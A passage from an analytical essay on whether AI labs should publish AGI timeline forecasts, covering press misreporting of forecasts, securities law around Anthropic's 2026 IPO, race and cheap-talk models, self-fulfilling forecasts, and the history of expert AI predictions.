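According to Brundage, people were discussing short timelines more openly by 2022. The worry about acceleration has also lost some force since then. In 2017, a statement that AGI might be ten years away could have brought a new competitor into the field. In 2026, Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion while telling investors about AI that would exceed top human experts, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes. One more forecast would probably alert few investors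 or rivals. A forecast could still do harm if it revealed which method was about to work, but a lab can leave that out.

### Whether dates change decisions

Brundage's main argument in 2022 was that people spent too much effort on timelines, though he said he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He thought surveys, reports and quotations from leading researchers had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, which was the most useful thing timeline research could do. People who weren't persuaded by this evidence were unlikely to be moved by slightly better versions of it.

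He also thought most things worth doing were the same on any reasonable timeline. His list included better risk assessment, coordination between developers, serious regulation, and getting competent people into companies and governments. He granted that one year and 100 years would call for different plans, but thought differences within a more realistic range mattered much less.

His best evidence came from his own work. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, partly because they knew what OpenAI and others were building. They were right, but he says the forecast didn't help them prepare much. Someone still had to examine each system, some of which had risks nobody could have foreseen, and persuade people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. This is one person's experience, but it is an unusually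 direct test of whether an accurate forecast from inside a lab is useful.

The best reply came from a commenter who argued that if a project to address AI in the next ten years costs billions, twice the chance of AGI in that period can justify spending twice as much. Brundage agreed that buying computing power for a preferred lab might be such a case, and said he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay.

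Another commenter noted that timelines affect the value of work outside AI. On this view, a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is worth less than half as much to someone whose median for AGI is 20 years away. Under the invented forecast in the first section, AGI has a 77% chance of arriving by the end of 2040, so a project that produces results only after that date has a 23% chance of doing so in a world without AGI.

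Labs themselves face decisions of this kind. The Business Times reports that Anthropic has more than $500 billion in spending commitments for the coming years. Whether that is prudent depends heavily on how capable AI will be in 2028 and in 2035, so the company has presumably considered the question. Brundage's argument is a reason to spend less time producing forecasts, but a much weaker reason to withhold one that already exists, because publishing a page of probabilities takes little effort.

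A copy of Brundage's essay on LessWrong now opens with "I no longer stand by this post", but most likely someone else reposted the essay and then changed their own views. The note gives no reason. The copy is abridged, and an edit in it withdraws support for Cotra's report in favour of a different forecast, although the original essay doesn't name her report. The original, on the Effective Altruism Forum, has no such disavowal.

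*Enough about AI timelines* makes the argument more combatively, from the standpoint of someone who wants AI development paused. It argues that if a pause is a good idea now, it is a good idea whether AGI is three or eight years away, and that an intervention that depends on every small update to timelines is probably too fragile to be worth working on. The essay suggests that people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer, but accepts that a good estimate can inform a person's work and help persuade others.

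This argument works for people who have already chosen a policy that suits every timeline. Most governments haven't, and as the previous section showed, whether it is worth starting a slow programme early can depend on the chance of AGI within a few years. But the essay makes a fair point about updates. A median that moves from 2031 to 2032 changes very few plans, and publishing every such move attracts more attention than the change deserves.

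### Headlines

Some press coverage of published forecasts will be inaccurate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a new forecasting model that December. News outlets then reported that the group had pushed its predictions back by several years. In January 2026, the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and attributed some of the errors to the Washington Post.

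According to the correction, several outlets implied that the group had been confident of a 2027 date, although it had stressed its uncertainty. Several compared the old *most likely* year with a new figure based on median estimates. Some also attributed the forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but it used the estimates of his co-author Eli Lifland, whose timelines are longer.

Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast appear to have moved later when it hasn't changed. In the invented forecast from the first section, the most likely year (the mode) was 2028 and the median was 2031. A reporter who cited the mode last year and the median this year would announce a three-year delay, even though the forecaster hadn't changed any probabilities.

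In this case the forecasts had moved later, but by less than readers might have thought. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese editor 一色, compared the old 2027 date with the new model's date of May 2031 for automated coding and described a delay of about four years, though it explained that the new dates were representative values from a probability model. Nine months after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

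| Comparison | Earlier date | Date in January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| 一色's comparison | 2027 | May 2031 | About 4 years |
| Voss's comparison | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |

The first two rows use the group's medians from April 2025 and follow its convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 until January 2025, but he moved it to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out. The 2034 in Voss's story seems to be the model's date for superintelligence, a more advanced milestone than AGI. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's story, dates superintelligence to 2034 and mentions that 2027 had been only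 the "most likely" year for fully autonomous coding.

The group accepted some responsibility, admitting that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the comparison tricky. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default, added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, and published a history of both men's medians going back to 2018. It didn't mention another likely cause, which is that a year in a scenario's title sticks in readers' minds whatever the foreword says.

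Misreporting is a plausible reason for other organisations to keep quiet, but it didn't stop the AI Futures Project, which published another update in April 2026. Its experience suggests that a forecaster should lead with the same statistic every time and print last year's figure next to this year's, so that a reporter in a hurry has the right comparison. Voss's article shows that this won't prevent every error, but silence wouldn't have prevented that one either, because the article's figures were already public.

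Forecasters also risk being called discredited if their date passes without AGI. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that some people were already preparing to say this about anyone who had thought a radical transformation possible in 2027, partly to scare others out of giving similar warnings. He thinks such forecasters should lose only a little credibility if 2027 turns out to be ordinary.

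Readers can estimate how much one year's outcome should change their trust in a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of some dramatic event in 2027 and another gives 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the second forecaster had given that outcome a 99% chance and the first 70%, so the evidence favours the second by 0.99 / 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. If the event does happen, the evidence favours the first by 30 to 1. A year without the event is therefore weak evidence against someone who said 30%, though it would be strong evidence against someone who said 95%.

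### Trouble with the term

A lab may also avoid dates for AGI because it no longer likes the term. In August 2025, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term because people define it in different ways. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, said in remarks carried by Antena 3 that it made sense to talk about a distant general system when AI could only play chess or Go, but that the label means less now that systems are already fairly general. *Enough about AI timelines* goes further, claiming that AGI has more or less arrived and that people no longer agree on what their timelines lead up to.

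The first section gave grounds for taking these stated reasons seriously, since two survey questions with similar meanings produced medians 69 years apart. But the vagueness of "AGI" is a reason to define the event more carefully, and many people who dislike the word have done so. The AI Futures Project gives dates for an "automated coder" and for "TED-AI", short for top-expert-dominating AI. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", the term it used in its 2025 forecast to the White House.

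In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic still used the term "powerful AI" for systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to The Business Times. These systems would also control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human help. That description is specific enough to forecast, and at least as specific as the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Press coverage of the prospectus doesn't seem to mention a date for powerful AI. If Anthropic did leave one out, the vagueness of "AGI" can't explain why.

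### Securities law

US securities law gives companies a reason to be careful about dates, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have cited it as a reason for withholding one. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the document contains a materially false or misleading statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them.

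Predictions normally get more legal protection than statements of fact. Cooley's *Special Note Regarding Forward-Looking Statements*, part of the law firm's guide to drafting an S-1, explains that a company must identify its projections and plans as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could make them wrong. However, the safe harbour Congress created in 1995 excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A company going public must instead rely on court decisions, which also give weight to specific warnings but offer less certainty.

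An AGI date would also be an opinion. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A lab that wrote "we expect AGI by 2028" while half its senior researchers expected it after 2035 might have to disclose the disagreement. Disclosing it would improve the forecast, but the company's lawyers might well prefer not to publish one.

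Anthropic made its IPO prospectus public on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the filing at 335 pages. The listed risks include the possibility that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have good legal reasons to include such warnings, and a warning about rapid progress does not need a date.

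In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the core of the business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also thinks the company played down the danger to sound as much like a normal business as possible. An investor might reasonably want to know when Anthropic expects to close the loop and how likely it is to succeed.

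The two companies' statements elsewhere don't fit a general policy of silence, so lawyers may not be the reason they left dates out. In September 2026, while Anthropic's registration was under way, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents directed by an AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet within six to 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That is a dated forecast of capability, though it concerns a danger rather than a product.

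OpenAI has also kept giving dates. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) states that OpenAI had also filed a confidential S-1. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety", according to Digital Journal's *Altman tells Fortune OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026). That month, OpenAI repeated its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Securities law may have affected how the companies phrased their dates, but it didn't stop them from giving dates.

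The legal case for silence also weakens once a company goes public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the 1995 safe harbour can now cover its ordinary public forecasts unless they concern another excluded transaction. In a private lawsuit, the company is protected if it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that whoever made it knew it was false. An honest probability, published with reasons it might be wrong, fits those conditions fairly well.

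Listing doesn't remove the commercial risk, since shares may fall if a company forecasts later AGI and rise if it forecasts earlier AGI. But Anthropic has already published information about its schedule that investors might not welcome. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He said the delay would last longer if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

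### Contracts that mention AGI

OpenAI has had a further complication, because its agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to reaching AGI. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's payments and rights depended on that verification.

A statement that AGI was 50% likely by 2029 would not have triggered anything, because a forecast isn't a declaration. But if OpenAI had published a detailed definition alongside its forecast, Microsoft could have quoted that definition in a dispute about whether a system qualified as AGI. Investors would also have inferred from an early date that OpenAI expected its payments to Microsoft to change soon.

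Neither company appears to have named this incentive as a reason for avoiding dates. OpenAI could have avoided most of the difficulty by stating that its forecast used a separate definition and had no bearing on the contract. It could also have forecast its automated researcher instead, with a probability, and left the panel to judge AGI.

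## What formal models say publication does

Since 2013, researchers have mathematically studied a version of the fear of speeding up a race to AGI. Economists have separate theories about when to believe an interested party's claim and about forecasts that change what they predict. None of the models below includes a published AGI date, so applying them here requires extra assumptions, some of which reverse their conclusions.

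### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

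A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For each of three states of knowledge, the model is solved for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own safety level alone.

**Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if µ/(*en*) is above 1.

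When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they seldom win, and so have little to lose by taking fewer safety precautions.

When every team knows every team's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up no longer gains by overtaking when these are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a margin of 0.2 leaves the leader with a safety level of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, whereas a margin of 1 allows complete safety.

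The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top row fits the paper's best-known finding, that more information means more danger. The middle row only partly fits, because teams that already know their own capability become safer when they learn each other's. Armstrong and colleagues discuss this exception in the body of the paper but leave it out of their conclusion. With five bitter rivals, knowledge of any kind makes little difference, and most of the danger comes from the number of teams.

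The 2013 paper described total ignorance as close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today's labs measure their own progress closely, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability

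exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high values the state with the better score always wins, as in the earlier model. If one of two equally matched states cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when *m* is 1, to 65% when *m* is 6 and to 88% when *m* is 20.

Public knowledge helps when it reveals a wide gap between states, because they then compete less. States that discover they are level are tempted to cut safety, though the temptation is strong only when a small cut gives a large advantage. In the paper's main example (enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6.

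Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early in a field's development and high near the end. If they are right, openness about capabilities gets riskier as AGI approaches, just when outsiders most want it.

Both models are very simple. Each team chooses its safety level once and always gives up a unit of speed for each unit of safety. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause harm too, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know. That version is probably closer to AI, where several labs run powerful systems at the same time.

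### A rival's capability is not an arrival date

In both race models, teams may learn how capable their rivals are, but they never learn when anyone will finish. The results therefore don't apply directly to published timelines.

A lab that gives a 50% chance that *someone* will build AGI by 2030 tells its rivals nothing about who is ahead. If the lab gives a 50% chance that it will build AGI *itself* by 2030, a rival whose own median is 2036 may conclude that it is far behind, and a rival whose own median is 2030 may conclude that it is level. In the race models, a race is more dangerous when the gap between competitors is narrow, so the same announcement could calm one rival and alarm another.

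A published date could also change things that the models hold fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect fast progress probably also believe the race is decisive. A lab that reads "AGI by 2028" might decide that the hard scientific questions are settled and that small advantages now matter, which would give it a reason to cut corners even if it learned nothing about its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise risks needlessly. Their example was the excitement about language models in 2023, which looks better founded now than it did then, but the warning still applies to any date that is much too early.

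An early date might also attract new competitors. In the table above, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when everyone knows every team's capabilities.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) comes closer to the question of dates, though without equations. Bostrom separates openness about science and source code from openness about "capabilities and expectations", which includes a developer's expected timeline. Sharing code narrows the gaps between developers and can make it impossible for the leader to pause. In his example, a leader needs six months to make a finished system controllable, but in a close race a less careful developer would overtake it. Publishing a forecast gives rivals no code, so it doesn't narrow the gap in this way.

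Bostrom finds that openness about expectations would have mixed effects. It could worsen a race, but it would also help society prepare and direct money to safety research when the need is greatest. Governments could more easily tell when to take control of a leading project, which could be good or bad. He notes that outsiders can plan without technical details. The race models leave these benefits out, so they can show that information does some harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefits.

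### Cheap talk

The race models also assume that information is true. But a lab that publishes a forecast has money at stake, and outsiders can't check what its leaders believe. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the two want somewhat different decisions.

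Suppose a lab knows the chance of AGI within five years, and listeners start out thinking every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Listeners want to believe the truth, but the lab wants them to believe a figure 10 percentage points too high, perhaps to impress investors. If listeners believed its numbers, a lab that knew the chance was 30% would announce 40%. Listeners would learn to subtract 10 points, the lab would start adding 20, and exact figures would soon give listeners no information.

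A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the lab announces only "low", meaning below 30%, or "high", meaning above 30%. Listeners then believe the midpoint of the announced range, which is 15% or 65%. A lab that knows the chance is exactly 30% would like them to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A lab that knows the chance is below 30% does better by saying "low", and one that knows it is above 30% does better by saying "high", so listeners can trust both messages.

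Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the rule for where the boundaries between ranges must fall. If the bias is *b*, neighbouring boundaries satisfy

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*.

For the lab in the example, the rule gives these results:

| Lab's bias | Most detailed message that listeners can trust |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0–4%, 4–16%, 16–36%, 36–64% or 64–100% |
| 10 points | 0–30% or 30–100% |
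| 25 points or more | Nothing |

The ranges get wider in the direction the lab wants to exaggerate. A lab that benefits from short timelines can be fairly precise when it says AGI is unlikely soon, but not when it says AGI is likely soon.

All this assumes that listeners know the size and direction of the bias, and often they don't. A lab might want investors to expect AGI early and regulators to expect it late. A public statement reaches both groups, so these incentives may partly cancel, which could make a public date more informative than one given privately to investors.

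If a lab wants an investor to say yes whatever the truth is, nothing it says about its date can help the investor decide. Comparisons may still be informative. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one a buyer takes. By saying which is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer benefits too. Similarly, a lab might be believable when it says that automated coding will arrive before capable household robots, even if its dates for both are uninformative. Wolitzky isn't sure how robust such results are, because a seller with even a slight preference for one message might send it whether or not it is true.

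Real companies also face consequences for some false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and information that senders can withhold but not falsify at the other. A lab's forecast date is further from cheap talk if shareholders can sue over it, or if the lab gives a definition of AGI and a probability that someone will later score.

### When silence is informative

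Outsiders can infer more from silence when the missing information is something they could check. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an analysis of this situation in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the central argument, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose auditors have measured what share of the research AI leads at each of four labs, and the figures are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Investors reward high figures. If all four labs keep quiet, investors assume each is at the average, 25%, so the lab at 40% publishes. The average of the other three is 20%, so the lab at 30% publishes too, and then the lab at 20% does so for the same reason. Investors can then infer that the silent lab's figure is 10%.

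The argument fails if investors aren't sure that a lab has a figure to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a sender whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. Suppose half of all labs have no usable measurement, a quarter have good news and a quarter have bad news. If the labs with good news publish, only a third of the silent labs are hiding bad news, so a lab's silence is weak evidence that its news is bad. Companies sometimes avoid collecting data so that nobody can later demand it, and a lab could avoid making an internal forecast for the same reason.

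Publication can also hurt a lab, because it may help competitors. The audience's wishes may be unclear too, which is the exception named in the full title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog piece. A high figure for automated research might please investors and frighten regulators. A reader who doesn't know which audience the lab is worried about can't tell whether a silent lab has a high figure or a low one.

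Unravelling doesn't start with AGI dates, because a lab whose true median is 2029 can't prove it, and a lab whose true median is 2040 could also announce 2029. The honest lab gains little by publishing its date, so others learn little from its silence. Silence about a measurement such as perplexity can be more informative. Once OpenAI had published its figures, other labs could have published theirs, so their silence became somewhat informative, although they might also have been protecting trade secrets.

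In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) asks the reader to imagine investing in a company's first share offering. The managers present audited accounts, an earnings forecast reviewed by the company's bankers, and a demonstration of its technology. Usually no one plays the auditor's role for a lab's AGI forecast. An outsider who received the forecast confidentially, as described earlier, could do so by checking it against the lab's internal budget. This would show that the lab acts on the forecast, but not that the forecast is reliable.

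### Forecasts that change their own chances

Even an honest and credible date could turn out wrong because people respond to it. Let *p* be the published probability that AGI will arrive by some year. Suppose that a high figure attracts money and talent, so that

chance = 0.3 + 0.4*p*.

This forecast is partly self-fulfilling. Now suppose instead that a high figure alarms governments, which then slow development:

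chance = 0.7 − 0.4*p*.

This one is partly self-defeating.

| Published probability | Chance if self-fulfilling | Chance if self-defeating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |

A published figure is accurate only if it equals the event's chance of happening once the figure is published. That figure is 50% in both the self-fulfilling case, where *p* = 0.3 + 0.4*p*, and the self-defeating case, where *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. A forecaster who starts at 90% and keeps replacing the figure with the chance it produces will approach 50% in both cases. The published figures go 90%, 66%, 56%, 53% when the forecast is self-fulfilling, and 90%, 34%, 56%, 47% when it is self-defeating.

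People who score the forecasts later can't tell the two cases apart from the track record. If the forecaster announces 50% on many such questions, half of the events happen in either case, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. But announcing 50% instead of 0% raised the chance of the event by 20 points in one case and lowered it by 20 in the other. The 0% row also doesn't show what would have happened if the forecaster had kept quiet, since people would then have acted on what they already believed.

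A useful warning can also score badly. In the self-defeating case, a forecaster who publishes a 90% chance of disaster lowers the chance to 34%. The warning has succeeded, but the forecaster should expect a Brier score of about 0.54, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

If the effect is stronger, the Brier score can stop rewarding honesty. Suppose the chance of the event is 0.1 + 0.8*p*, where *p* is the announced probability. The only accurate forecast is still 50%, with an expected score of 0.25. Announcing 100% makes the chance 90% and gives an expected score of 0.10. Announcing 0% makes the chance 10% and gives the same expected score. The accurate forecast therefore has the worst (highest) expected score. The usual argument for the Brier score doesn't apply here because it assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event.

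There may also be more than one accurate forecast. If investors fund a project only when its published chance of success is at least 50%, and its real chance is 80% with their money and 20% without it, then forecasts of 80% and 20% are both accurate. A lab could honestly publish either, and its choice would largely decide the outcome.

Researchers could measure such effects on short-range milestones. A forecaster might write down probabilities for 200 milestones, publish a random half and seal the rest. If 60 of the 100 published milestones came true and only 45 of the sealed ones did, publication probably helped bring them about. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can run this test on AGI itself.

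### Evidence that forecasts change behaviour

Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic AGI forecasts to bring in funding and talent and make regulation seem urgent. They think pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how large the effects are. They also write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, which suggests that the effect on government policy may be small, though investors could still respond strongly.

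Their main example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became an industry-wide target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. The Semiconductor Industry Association built its technology roadmaps around it, which helped companies, investors and governments plan together. Moore was well placed to judge, but nobody can observe how fast chips would have improved without the target. Companies could also use Moore's law to work out what to achieve next, whereas a bare AGI date gives a developer no such steps.

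Evidence about the effects of publishing AGI timelines is hard to interpret. Many people reportedly shortened their timelines after METR's assessment of Anthropic, but they were reacting to measurements, not a published date, and a change in beliefs doesn't show that anyone changed their investments or cut safety work. A convincing study would need forecasts published at times unrelated to technical news, because otherwise the same breakthrough could prompt both the forecast and the investment.

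Emery-Xu and colleagues chose several cases from the Cold War and the Second World War to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up competing. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

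The authors argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But the Soviet Union had few missiles, so credible disclosure would have meant admitting weakness. The boast also concerned existing weapons, not a future date. It's unclear how much the boast added to what the Air Force already believed.

The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had a more visible effect. President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite project, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. However, Sputnik was a demonstration that anyone could verify, so it is poor evidence about the effect of a forecast.

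The atomic bomb is a closer parallel, because timing estimates played a part. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States could predict the remaining time accurately. It then greatly increased funding, to 0.4% of GDP by 1944. But the estimates were secret, and the physics behind them was also a good reason to spend more, so we can't isolate the effect of a forecast from this case, let alone the effect of a published one.

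Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. A mistaken belief about a rival's progress helped start that race, which continued after the belief was corrected. If AGI dates work in a similar way, a lab that publishes a date that is much too early may not be able to undo the effect by publishing a later one.

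## Collected predictions and expert surveys

The harm that mistaken AGI dates could do depends partly on how common they are. People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that by 2018 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had counted around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality. So far, only predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong, because their dates have passed. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of reliability, such as whether experts agree with one another and whether rewording a question changes their answers.

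### An archive of 95 dates

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a smaller archive of 257 predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected them by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 were predictions of when AI with human-like abilities would arrive.

The 95 predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median expert's answer. If someone had predicted only superintelligence or only a partial AI, he used the date unchanged, because the archive held about as many of one kind of prediction as of the other.

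This involved some guesswork because a phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away. Armstrong read extracts from the original texts to decide which was meant.

The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. They tended to cluster 16 to 25 years after the year of writing, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 that they counted as non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found that the predictions did not fit it. Only 12 of the 55 people whose life expectancy they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death.

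Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failed predictions. The comparison with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert, but did have one for predictions based on "expert authority", which seems to cover both experts' unexplained intuitions and laypeople's appeals to experts. That column marks 62 predictions, which is also the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree they made the error.

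Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach was counted as an expert. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by people's actual fields. "AGI researchers" here means people working on general intelligence, not on AI for particular tasks.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
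|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. That window is wider than the original one, so percentages for it aren't comparable with the earlier 34% and 39%.

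The comparison with past failures doesn't depend on the spreadsheet mistake, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. They had put AI about as many years away as the other predictions did. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date fell before 2012, so the failures can't include longer forecasts such as "60 years" made in 1970.

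A forecast of "20 years" can also be wrong when made in one decade and right when made in another. People who said it in 1970 were wrong, but people who said it in 2010 were predicting 2030 and had seen 40 more years of research. A later section explains why AI can stay "20 years away" for decades without anyone being badly calibrated.

Research on expert judgment gave Armstrong and Sotala better grounds for doubting AGI forecasts. Experts tend to do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, but AGI is a single event, and forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. People can often estimate how long a large amount of known work will take, but they can't say when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala think a forecast based on steadily growing computing power needs an argument that AGI requires no new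 ideas, and they found that many such forecasts lacked one.

### Optimists, and the dates that get published

People who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to choose a career in it, which could make experts' dates too early even if each expert answers honestly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* used an edited version of the same archive to estimate the size of the effect. The median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Those other AI researchers gave dates several decades earlier than people outside both groups.

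AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, since wishful thinking and other causes might explain part of them. It also accepts that AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they knew more. The samples were small, with 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000, 16 by other AI researchers, and six each by futurists and others. People who joined a lab because it was trying to build AGI were selected in the same way, so the bias probably affects lab staff too, separately from any commercial motive.

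Predictions that AI will arrive soon are also more likely to reach the public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People also tend to publish views they think others don't hold, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

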